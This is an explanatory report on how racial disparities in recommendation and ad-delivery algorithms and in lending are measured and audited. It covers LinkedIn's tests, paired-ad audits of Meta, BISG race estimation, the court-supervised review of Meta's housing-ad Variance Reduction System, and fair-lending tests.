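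LinkedIn used the viewer measure on a system that recommends items, apparently jobs, and kept six racial and ethnic groups separate. The groups' 96% confidence intervals for ranking quality all overlapped, so it again concluded that bias was low.

However, every group's ranking quality was below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the test excluded members outside the US and residents of some US states with restrictive privacy laws. If they are right, the excluded people received noticeably better recommendations than those in the test, and the comparison between racial groups may not hold for them. LinkedIn formally defines this measure as a comparison of each group with the overall average, but because of these exclusions, the company based its conclusion mainly on whether the groups' intervals overlapped.

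### What LinkedIn's tests could have missed

Combining groups can hide a disparity. If the member-ranking system placed Hispanic members slightly too high and Black members too low, the two errors could cancel out. The test also could not detect a bias against Asian members, because they were in the comparison group. LinkedIn combined groups because six groups can form 30 pairings of one group directly above another, and members of small groups seldom appear next to each other.

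The relevance-gap test is also lenient because it flags only negative results. Suppose white members are on average 0.01 more relevant than the Black members just below them, while Black members are on average 0.09 more relevant than the white members just below them. The system passes because both figures are positive, but Black members may have needed a much bigger advantage to be ranked above white members. And if LinkedIn judges relevance by what users do, such as whom recruiters contact, the measure will treat any bias in those choices as correct.

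Using estimated race tends to make measured gaps smaller than the real ones in both tests, especially the relevance gap, which depends on the race of two people. Suppose two groups are the same size and BISG gives each person an 80% probability of belonging to one group and a 20% probability of belonging to the other. If the probabilities are correct, 68% of the weight in a group's average comes from people who belong to it. In an average over pairs, only about 46% of the weight (0.68 × 0.68) comes from pairs in which both people belong to the intended groups. The calculation also assumes that neighbours' races are unrelated, and Osoba and colleagues say the effect of this assumption is unknown. Their confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in BISG.

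Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is also a weak way to find a difference. If average ranking quality is 0.60 for one group and 0.57 for another, each with a standard error of 0.009, the 95% intervals run from 0.582 to 0.618 and from 0.552 to 0.588. They overlap, so the system passes. But the difference between the groups is 0.03, plus or minus 0.025, which is statistically significant. When two groups have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only if the difference is at least about 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test needs about 2.8. Some strictness is reasonable with six groups, because the 15 pairwise comparisons would otherwise produce too many false alarms, but standard corrections address this while testing the differences directly.

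Even a direct test with no significant result would not show that the groups were treated equally. An estimated gap of 1% would not be significant with a margin of error of either 2% or 20%, but only the smaller margin would rule out a large disparity. To support a claim of equal treatment, LinkedIn would have to decide how large a gap matters and then show that its confidence interval excludes gaps of that size. It has published neither the estimated gaps nor the widths of their confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large a disparity its tests would have missed.

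## Can outsiders measure disparities without the platform's race data?

Researchers have measured racial disparities in Meta's ad delivery without race data from the company. They bought ads like any other advertiser and showed them to people whose race they knew from voter records. The method relies on Meta's tools for advertisers, so it can't test a feed or a search ranking.

### Running two ads at once

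Researchers can learn little about the delivery algorithm from a single ad. If more white people than Black people see it, white people may have been online more that day, or rival advertisers may have bid more for Black users. The ad's budget also affects who sees it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran identical ads on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets but less than 45% at high ones.

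The solution is to compare two ads:

1. The auditor picks two ads that differ in what they offer, such as two jobs or two colleges.
2. The auditor gives both ads the same audience, budget and objective, such as getting clicks.
3. Both ads run at the same time.
4. The auditor compares the racial mix of the people who saw each one.

Both ads target the same users and compete with the same advertisers, so any difference in who sees them must come from how the algorithm responds to the ads themselves. Researchers call this difference skew. If both ads reach an audience that is 60% Black, there is no skew, even if the auditor's list was half Black and half white.

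### Finding out who saw the ads

Meta tells advertisers how many people in each region saw an ad, but not their race. North Carolina's voter file lists voters' names, addresses and race, and Meta lets advertisers upload such a list as an audience. Ali and colleagues built one audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and a second with the regions swapped.

| | Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington | Charlotte, Greensboro and two other regions |
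|---|---|---|
| Audience A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Audience B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

If an ad is targeted at audience A and someone in Charlotte sees it, that person is listed as a Black voter. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers ignored those views.

Swapping the regions prevents a regional difference from looking like a racial one. Suppose an ad for cheap houses appeals more to people in Charlotte, whatever their race, and 60% of its viewers live there. The ad would seem to have a 60% Black audience with list A and a 40% Black audience with list B. The average is 50%, so the auditor would correctly find no racial skew.

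Only a few states record race in their public voter files. The audits compare only Black and white voters, who don't know they are part of an experiment.

### What the audits found

Ali and colleagues targeted ads for 11 kinds of job at the same audience. The people who saw their lumber industry ads were over 70% white, while those who saw their janitor ads were over 75% Black. They did not swap the regions for these job ads, so local differences in interest may explain part of the gap.

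They did swap the regions for their housing ads. Some of these ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others one that was only 51% Black. A generic ad linking to Google, which ran at the same time, had an audience similar to the first group's, so the 72% figure alone doesn't show a skew towards Black users. Measured against that ad's audience, the algorithm was steering some housing ads away from Black users.

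Another experiment, which measured gender, suggests that the algorithm doesn't simply respond to who clicks. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost fully transparent, so people saw only a white square. Men still made up a larger share of the audience for the masculine images than for the feminine ones. Viewers couldn't see the images, so Facebook's software was probably classifying them itself.

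Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, later applied the method to college ads. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and the researchers suspected that Meta's algorithm had learned this pattern. They paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. Each ad ran for one day on a $50 budget and targeted 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters.

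The measure of skew is the Black share of the for-profit ad's viewers minus the Black share of the public ad's viewers. To test whether it could be due to chance, the researchers divide it by its standard error:

Z = skew / √(s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the Black share of both ads' viewers combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who saw each ad. The researchers counted a Z above 1.64 as significant. If 1,500 people see each ad and half of them are Black, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a skew of 3 points is just large enough to be significant.

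With neutral ads that showed only a campus or logo, the for-profit college reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the skew was significant in five. With ads like the colleges' own, which often showed students' faces, the skew was larger and was significant for all three pairs. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, for example, it rose from 7 points in one of the neutral-ad tests to 11 points with these ads.

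The researchers also tested three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. An ad for one of them, DeVry, reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State. The skew was significant for two of the three universities.

Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta's algorithm discriminates by race, but their results establish only that it delivers the two kinds of ad differently, not why. The colleges also differ in how well known they are and in who has visited their websites, and an outsider can't fully control for these differences. In disparate-impact terms, the audit shows an unequal result, which Meta could still try to justify.

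These ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024, so the findings may not describe Meta's current algorithm. Later audits have covered different questions. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta applies to ads for housing, jobs and credit but does not require for education ads. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) helped a US state agency that was advertising small-business support on Google. They found that Google had shown the ads disproportionately to users it labelled male, but they did not measure race.

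### Using estimated race instead of voter records

An auditor could work in more states by estimating race with BISG. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied what this would do to a paired-ad audit. They applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% cut-off. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black. (Xin and colleagues, who also used first names, found that only 22% of the people labelled Black in the same state were white.)

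These errors make the two halves of the audience more alike, which reduces the measured skew. Suppose an auditor uploads 10,000 people labelled Black, of whom about 5,000 are Black, and 10,000 labelled white, of whom 1,440 are Black. A job ad reaches 8% of the Black people and 12% of everyone else, while a comparison ad reaches 10% of everyone.

| | Viewers labelled Black | Viewers labelled white | Share labelled Black |
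|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison ad | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Job ad, BISG labels | 1,000 | 1,142 | 47% |
| Job ad, if every label were correct | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |

The true skew is 10 points, but the auditor measures about 3. Imana and colleagues prove that, in their model, labelling errors always reduce the measured skew and never create a false one.

The model assumes that the algorithm treats Black people the same way whether BISG labels them correctly or not. A real algorithm may respond to where people live, and BISG is better at identifying Black people in heavily Black areas. If the algorithm steers an ad away from those areas, the labels could exaggerate the skew, as they did with the racial gap in car insurance premiums in Xin and colleagues' study.

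The usual corrections don't work here because they require both racial probabilities and an outcome for each person. The auditor has the probabilities but not the individual outcomes, because Meta reports only how many people in each region saw the ad.

Imana and colleagues propose a correction that needs only these totals and the error rates of the labels. Let b be the share of Black people who saw the job ad and w the share of everyone else. In the example, the auditor knows that:

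5,000b + 5,000w = 1,000

1,440b + 8,560w = 1,142

The solution is 8% for b and 12% for w, which are the true figures. The auditor can then estimate how many Black and white people saw each ad and test for skew again.

The researchers tested the correction on simulated ads. With an audience of 10,000 and about 650 viewers per ad, labelling errors hid true skews of roughly 4 to 13 points, and the correction revealed them. Larger audiences and a higher cut-off for the labels also helped, though a higher cut-off leaves more people out.

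However, the test treats the corrected numbers as direct counts of viewers. In the example above, the correction raises Z from about 2.1 to 5.8 without any new data. An auditor using the test would therefore find skew by chance more often than the intended 5%. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they used fixed delivery rates with no random variation.

The auditor also has to know the error rates for the people in the audience, which requires recorded race for at least some similar people. Error rates from North Carolina may be wrong for states whose voter files don't record race, which are the states where the method would be most useful.

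### Asking the platform for its scores

An auditor could learn more by testing the algorithm's predictions directly. Platforms calculate relevance scores, which estimate how likely each user is to respond to an ad or post. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*, propose letting approved auditors query these scores:

1. The auditor recruits users whose race is known and sends the platform a list of them with a trial ad.
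2. The platform calculates each user's relevance score for the ad.
3. It counts how many people in each group received each score, and adds noise to the counts to give differential privacy.
4. The auditor compares the groups' scores.

The auditor never sees an individual's score or the platform's code. For a job ad, the auditor would compare only people qualified for the job and check whether each score is about equally common in every group.

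The noise means that the audit needs more people. Let α be the largest gap between groups that the auditor will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. The proposal requires this many qualified people in each group:

Without noise: (2/α²) × ln(2 × number of groups × number of possible scores / δ)

With noise: (8/α²) × ln(3 × number of groups × number of possible scores / δ)

With two groups, ten possible scores, an α of 10 percentage points and a δ of 5%, the audit needs about 1,340 people per group without noise and 5,670 with it. Noise usually multiplies the required sample size by about four, and never by more than 6.34.

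The actual increase could be much less than fourfold, because that figure comes from a cautious proof that reserves half of the permitted error for the noise. If the privacy parameter ε were 1, the noise would typically change each count by only one or two people, which hardly matters in a group of 1,340.

The proposal has bigger problems than sample size. The auditor must trust the platform to run the same algorithm it uses for real ads, though Imana and colleagues think legal penalties would discourage cheating. Equal scores also wouldn't guarantee equal delivery, because budgets and rival bids affect who sees an ad. The noise protects users from the auditor but not from the platform, which might guess people's race if it received a separate list for each group. The researchers had not built the system when they published the proposal, and building it would require a platform's cooperation.

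### User panels and donated data

Researchers can also recruit a panel of users who state their race and share what the platform shows them, often through a browser extension. This method, called data donation, can cover ordinary posts and recommendations as well as ads, and researchers don't have to estimate anyone's race.

But extensions work mainly on computers, and 98.3% of Facebook users use its phone app, according to a figure cited by Imana and colleagues. Researchers also need a different extension for each platform and have to update it when the website changes. Facebook has shut down accounts that New York University researchers used to study its ads.

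Panel data are also harder to interpret than paired ads. They are better at showing that people's feeds differ than at showing why. If Black and white members see different job posts, the algorithm may be treating them differently, or they may have searched for different jobs. Volunteers may also differ from other users.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. This is separate from the independent audits required by Article 37. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to request the data. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the platform can then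 ask for changes to the request, and the dispute may go to mediation.

Applications opened on 28 October 2025, and progress has been slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how a team applied for TikTok data that day. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing on five of seven points, although two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot for the scheme. Among other things, the team had not given enough evidence of its data security or its independence from commercial interests.

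Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for Big Tech data by 20 May 2026, but none had yet received any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). An EU official said the process was improving. On 19 May, the European Commission and national regulators met platforms to help launch the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

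Researchers can probably use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) to study ethnic disparities. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, says that the data must be necessary and proportionate for research on "systemic risks". These include risks to non-discrimination and the protection of minorities, according to a conference talk summarized in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

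Article 40 gives access to data the platform holds, but most platforms have no record of users' ethnicity. The DSA gives them little reason to create one, because it bans showing people ads based on profiling that uses ethnicity or other sensitive data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that this ban applies even if the platform has a legal basis for processing the data under EU privacy law. The ban doesn't rule out an audit, because it applies to showing ads, not to research.

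Researchers could recruit people who state their own ethnicity and ask the platform for those people's relevance scores. They would need a lawful way to link the scores to the stated ethnicities, and a regulator would have to accept that the link was necessary and proportionate. No data had been released by May 2026, so nobody had yet shown that such a request could succeed.

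## Did the court-supervised audit of Meta's housing ads work?

The audit confirmed that between May and August 2024, Meta met all eight targets for its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees housing ads. But the targets didn't require Meta to show housing ads to more people. Outside researchers reported in 2025 that VRS brings an ad's audience closer to the racial mix of the people eligible to see it, but that it also made ads reach about 10% fewer people for the same money.

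### From the complaint to the targets

The US housing department opened its own complaint against Meta, charged the company with discrimination and referred the matter to the Justice Department. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, the lawsuit alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on these characteristics when choosing who received housing ads. The lawsuit challenged Meta's own delivery decisions as well as the targeting options it gave advertisers.

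The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing, as Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) notes. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law then allowed. That sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value depended on what the company changed. Meta stopped letting housing advertisers use Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build VRS and not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options related to protected characteristics.

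After the settlement, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the court adopted them as an order. The targets rose twice during 2023 and were then to stay the same until the settlement's planned end on 27 June 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice.

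### How VRS changes who sees an ad

VRS applies when an advertiser declares that an ad is for housing. (Meta also looks for undeclared housing ads and refuses to run them.) VRS compares the ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people in that group who see this ad.

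Meta weights eligible users by how many ads they saw in those 30 days. Suppose an eligible audience has 100 white users who saw 300 ads each and 100 Black users who saw 200 each. White users account for 60% of the views, so VRS's target is to give them 60% of the housing ad's views, even though the two groups are the same size. If Meta generally shows more ads to one group, VRS carries that difference over to housing ads.

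For each ad, Meta takes a daily sample of up to 6,000 users from the eligible audience and estimates their race with BISG, using a 50% cut-off to label them white, Black, Hispanic or "other". It takes users' sex from their profiles. It then counts the views for each group and adds random noise to the counts to give differential privacy. Meta does not keep the racial estimates in its user database.

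To change an ad's audience, VRS intervenes in the auction that Meta runs each time it has space to show someone an ad. The ad with the highest total value wins:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. VRS multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $2, an action rate of 5% and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.13. If VRS raises the bid by 20%, the housing ad's total value becomes 0.14 and it wins.

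A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower each bid. As Imana and colleagues explain, the model receives the latest noisy measurement of the ad's audience and a numerical summary of the potential viewer, but not that person's race or sex. The summary must contain information related to race, or the adjustments could not shift the audience's racial mix. VRS therefore depends on the same kind of hidden proxies for race that can make a race-blind algorithm produce unequal results.

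### Variance and coverage

The settlement measures the difference between the two audiences by their variance:

Variance = ½ × (sum over all groups of |share of eligible views − share of the ad's views|)

This is unrelated to the usual statistical meaning of "variance". The invented example below shows an ad whose early viewers are disproportionately Black, then the same ad after VRS has adjusted its bids.

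| Group | Share of eligible views | Ad's views before adjustment | Difference | Ad's views after adjustment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 47% | 8 | 52% | 3 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 | 19% | 1 |
| Black | 15% | 27% | 12 | 20% | 5 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 | 9% | 1 |
| Sum of differences | | | 24 | | 10 |
| Variance | | | 12% | | 5% |

The formula halves the sum because each extra view for one group is also a missing view for another and so is counted twice. A variance of 12% means 12% of the ad's views would have to go to people in other groups for the two audiences to match.

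An ad can have low variance and still exclude a small group completely. If Black users account for 8% of the eligible views but none of the ad's views, and no other group loses share, the variance is only 8%.

Meta's targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within a set limit. There are eight targets, one for each combination of limit (5% or 10%), characteristic (race or sex) and view threshold (at least 300 views or more than 1,000). The table shows them alongside Meta's results for May to August 2024, which Guidehouse verified.

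| Measure | Target, 300+ views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |

Meta passed every test, but about one in six ads with at least 300 views still had a racial variance above 10%, and more than a third had a variance above 5%.

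The results had improved since VRS began. In early 2023, 75.6% of ads with at least 300 views were within 10% on estimated race, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report in the series. The figure was 81.3% at the end of 2023, when Meta met a higher target by only 1.2 percentage points. Guidehouse does not say what coverage would have been without VRS, so its figures can't show how much of the 83.8% was due to VRS.

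### What could Guidehouse check?

Guidehouse recalculated all eight results and found no difference from Meta's figures. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of eligible and actual views for each group, and Guidehouse put these totals into the variance formula. Guidehouse could therefore confirm that Meta had done the arithmetic correctly, but not that the totals were right.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created data for 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary housing ads. Meta ran the data through its own sampling and BISG software, and Guidehouse compared the output with its own calculations. After Guidehouse allowed for Meta's noise, the two counts of people in each racial group differed by at most 0.02%. This was a useful test of the software, but Meta ran it, so Guidehouse had to trust that real ads went through the same process.

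Sampling made little difference to the synthetic results. With the full eligible audiences, 53.5% of ads were within 5% on estimated race, compared with an average of 52.9% using Meta's samples. At the 10% limit, both figures were 78.05%.

The real system was less reliable because its sampling software was returning too few users. Meta discovered this while looking into the results of an earlier synthetic test. Guidehouse reported in March 2024 that between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 27% of samples were smaller than Meta had requested, and about 10% contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Meta replaced the software in January 2024. The review therefore led Meta to fix a real fault, even though Guidehouse had no access to the live system.

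Guidehouse treated a sample of 385 users as large enough because it gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This standard is lenient for a test with a variance limit of 5%, because the error in one group's eligible share could be as large as the limit. A sample of 6,000 users would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points. The low standard probably had little effect on the 2024 results, because 99.5% of ads had samples of more than 385 users every day.

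### How noise and racial labels affect the results

Noise usually makes an ad's variance look higher. If an ad's actual audience matched its eligible audience exactly, its true variance would be zero, and any random error would raise the measured variance. In Guidehouse's first synthetic dataset, noise reduced the share of ads with a variance within the 5% limit on estimated race from 54.2% to 32.9%. Nearly a third of those ads had a variance within one percentage point of the limit, so small errors moved many across it.

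In the 2024 synthetic data, by contrast, noise slightly increased the share of ads within 5%, from 53.5% to 54.1%. The effect on a single ad could be much larger. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%.

Guidehouse found two ways noise can increase coverage. If many ads are just above a limit, noise may move more ads below it than above it. Noise can also make a small group's total negative. Meta then replaces the total with zero, which can lower the ad's variance.

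Guidehouse concluded that noise probably reduced Meta's coverage in the real data, because more ads were just below the limits than just above them. This is plausible, but the real figures already included noise, so Guidehouse could not see where the ads would have fallen relative to the limits without it. Guidehouse's report does not give the privacy parameter, ε. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not share ε with the reviewer, but Guidehouse says the January 2023 agreement on the targets defines the noise settings.

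The choice of BISG cut-off also affects the results. In the synthetic data without noise, raising it from 50% to 60% increased the share of ads within 10% from 78.1% to 80.5%, but reduced the share within 5% from 53.5% to 52.2%. The change at the 10% limit is twice the margin by which Meta met that target at the end of 2023, although here a higher cut-off would have helped Meta. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% cut-off because it is common practice in industry and research.

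The accuracy of the racial labels is a bigger question. Meta had compared its BISG estimates with the answers of a paid panel, but Guidehouse's review includes no test against self-reported race. BISG's labelling errors tend to hide skew, so some ads that Guidehouse counted as within 10% may have had a higher true variance. VRS also uses these labels to adjust delivery, so it may do less for Black users whom BISG labels as white.

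Meta's racial calculation excludes views by users whose ZIP code area it can't estimate or whose area has fewer than 100 adults, and Meta doesn't estimate race for audiences of fewer than ten people. Guidehouse tested a worst case by counting every ad with a large discrepancy or a very small sample as a failure. Under that test, the share of ads within 10% on estimated race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

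Guidehouse's June 2024 report found that Meta had also left out some housing ads that advertisers had labelled as job or credit ads as well. VRS had still adjusted the delivery of these ads, and Meta met its targets when Guidehouse added them back.

### Testing VRS by buying ads

Unlike Guidehouse, Imana and colleagues tested the live system. They ran two copies of each ad and declared one a housing ad, which turned VRS on for that copy. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service.

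Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 views. It targeted 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers inferred viewers' race from their region, as in earlier paired-ad audits. They repeated each comparison with three sets of voters, giving 18 pairs for race and 18 for sex.

Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but with VRS it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

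These figures depend on the racial mix of the eligible audience, which Meta does not reveal. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of all their ads with VRS, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because VRS ads will tend to be close to their own average. However, about 43% of the uploaded voters whom Meta matched to user accounts were Black, which independently supports the estimate.

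The hair product ad shows the effect without needing such a precise baseline. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without VRS and 43% to 44% Black with it. The two copies in each pair went to different voters so that they wouldn't compete with each other. Rival advertisers could therefore have affected them differently, but that is unlikely to explain why racial variance fell in all 18 pairs.

Meta also extended VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) describes the extension as part of an effort to reduce discrimination by race and gender. But when Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black, and its variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta applied VRS much less strictly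 where no court required it. The researchers recommend that Meta publish its targets for job and credit ads.

### Fewer people for the same money

VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% across the 36 pairs, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12%.

The auction formula may explain why. If an ad reaches too few people in one group because Meta predicts they are unlikely to click, VRS has to raise the bid to show the ad to more of them. The advertiser pays for this, but Meta doesn't report the adjustments or their cost.

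VRS can also reduce a disparity by making everyone worse off, which researchers call levelling down. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, the copy with VRS reached fewer people in both groups. These were small campaigns with different audiences, so any one result could be due to chance. The average fall in reach is better evidence because it draws on all 36 pairs.

### What the targets leave out

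The targets do not prevent levelling down. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half Black and half white, and the ad reaches 600 white people and 400 Black people, once each. Meta could bring the variance to zero by reaching 500 people in each group, or by reaching only 400 in each, which would take the ad away from 200 white people without showing it to any more Black people. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements address this risk explicitly.

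Another problem is that variance is calculated from the number of views rather than the number of people who see an ad. In the researchers' example, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero for sex. They recommend counting people instead.

Coverage also counts an ad with 1,000 views as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet a target while leaving its largest ads unbalanced. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers used about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion total views. The racial target for ads with more than 1,000 views allows 19% of ads to exceed a variance of 10%. If these were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all views, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection.

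The researchers did not find that Meta had done this. Guidehouse's figures provide some evidence against it, because coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 views than for all ads with at least 300. But the figure for all ads above 1,000 views is weak evidence about ads with a million. Guidehouse had the number of views for every ad, so it could have calculated the share of all views that went to ads within each limit.

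### Would splitting the budget work better?

To test whether fairer delivery has to cost more, Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign using VRS. In the vast majority of 36 such comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person.

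This shows that VRS is not the cheapest way to reach all four groups, but splitting budgets by race is not a ready replacement. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, because some groups cost more to reach. They also had voters' recorded race, which housing advertisers don't have, and the settlement bars Meta from letting those advertisers target by race. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budgets itself, using the BISG estimates it already makes. Errors in those estimates might reduce the benefit, and openly assigning money by estimated race could raise legal objections that VRS avoids.

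### The case for the system

The Justice Department argued in January 2023 that the targets would let it hold Meta accountable, because they came with regular reviews and more than three years of court oversight. Kristen Clarke, who led its Civil Rights Division, called the agreement "a pivotal step". Unusually, the settlement made Meta measure its own ad delivery, meet numerical limits and let an outside firm publish the results, without requiring users to state their race.

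Meta defends its approach partly on privacy grounds. It does not store users' estimated race or give it to the model that adjusts bids, and it says the noise prevents anyone from working out a person's estimated race from the totals. Meta also told Guidehouse that noise increases variance on average, so the published results would tend to understate how well VRS was working. The large drop in coverage in the first synthetic test supports this argument, but the small increase in 2024 does not.

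The best evidence for VRS comes from its critics, whose tests found that it reduced large racial skews produced by Meta's ordinary algorithm. Whether this justifies a 10% loss of reach depends partly on the ad. If an ordinary campaign for a home hardly reaches Black users, VRS may show the home to people who would otherwise never have heard of it. If VRS mainly takes views away from a group that was seeing the ad more often, as with the hair product, the benefit is less clear.

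### Is anyone still checking?

Court oversight and the settlement's requirement that Meta run VRS were both due to end on 27 June 2026. Ebadolahi described the system as in use in July 2025. There appears to be no public confirmation that the oversight ended, that the parties extended it, or that Meta still uses VRS.

It is also unclear who, if anyone, reviews the system now. The Justice Department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 and updated that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so the list may be incomplete. Five more four-month reporting periods would have finished before the settlement was due to end.

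Outsiders could repeat Imana and colleagues' test if Meta still lets advertisers upload lists of people and declare ads as housing ads. Running three pairs of the hair product ad on the researchers' budget would cost $120.

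## How are lenders tested when they may not ask about race?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans racial discrimination in every kind of credit in the US. Meta could have asked all its users for their race, but Regulation B, which the consumer finance regulator (the CFPB) issues to implement the act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or ethnicity unless the loan is a mortgage. Lenders therefore test their car loans, credit cards and personal loans with estimated race, usually from BISG.

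### Where lenders can ask

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), an analysis of a state lending bill, regulators use these records to help choose which lenders to examine, and examiners then read the full loan files. The records can't prove discrimination by themselves, because they leave out much of what a lender knows about each borrower.

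Most race data in mortgage records are self-reported. But if someone applies in person and declines to answer, the lender must record a race based on the person's appearance or surname.

Small-business loans are due to become another exception. A 2010 law requires lenders to ask about the race of a business's main owners, but lenders don't have to comply with the CFPB's revised rule until 1 January 2028.

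Regulation B also lets any lender ask about race for a "self-test" of its compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer. If it corrects any problems it finds, it can generally keep the results from regulators and people who sue. Lenders still rely mostly on estimates of race. A self-test would have the usual problem of low response rates, and some applicants might suspect that their answers would affect the decision.

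### Comparing approvals and prices

A fair-lending test starts with approval rates. Suppose 2,000 people apply to a lender for personal loans. Their BISG probabilities add up to 400 Black and 1,600 white applicants, and the probabilities of the people it approves add up to 180 and 960. The approval rates are 45% and 60%. Testers usually report the ratio between them:

Adverse impact ratio = group's approval rate / comparison group's approval rate = 45% / 60% = 0.75

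Many testers borrow the 80% benchmark from employment law, and this lender would fail it. They also check whether the gap could be due to chance. Both checks are useful because a lender with millions of applicants can have a tiny gap that is statistically significant, while a small lender can have a large gap that isn't.

To compare prices, testers often divide the gap between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all borrowers' rates. If Black borrowers pay 18.9% on average, white borrowers pay 18.0%, and the standard deviation is 6 points, the result is 0.15. This comparison covers only people who got loans. A lender that turned away most of its higher-risk Black applicants could have a small price gap for that reason alone, so testers need to look at approvals and prices together.

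### Adding controls

The next step is to compare applicants who are similar in ways that legitimately matter to a lender. The table divides the same 2,000 applicants by credit score.

| Credit score | Black applicants | Approved | White applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 75 (75%) | 1,000 | 750 (75%) |
| Low | 300 | 105 (35%) | 600 | 210 (35%) |
| All | 400 | 180 (45%) | 1,600 | 960 (60%) |

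If Black and white applicants with similar credit scores have the same chance of approval, scores account for the whole gap in approval rates. To account for more factors, testers use a regression instead of a table. They have to choose the controls carefully, because if a lender treats people in mostly Black areas worse, controlling for ZIP code will hide some of the disparity the test is meant to find.

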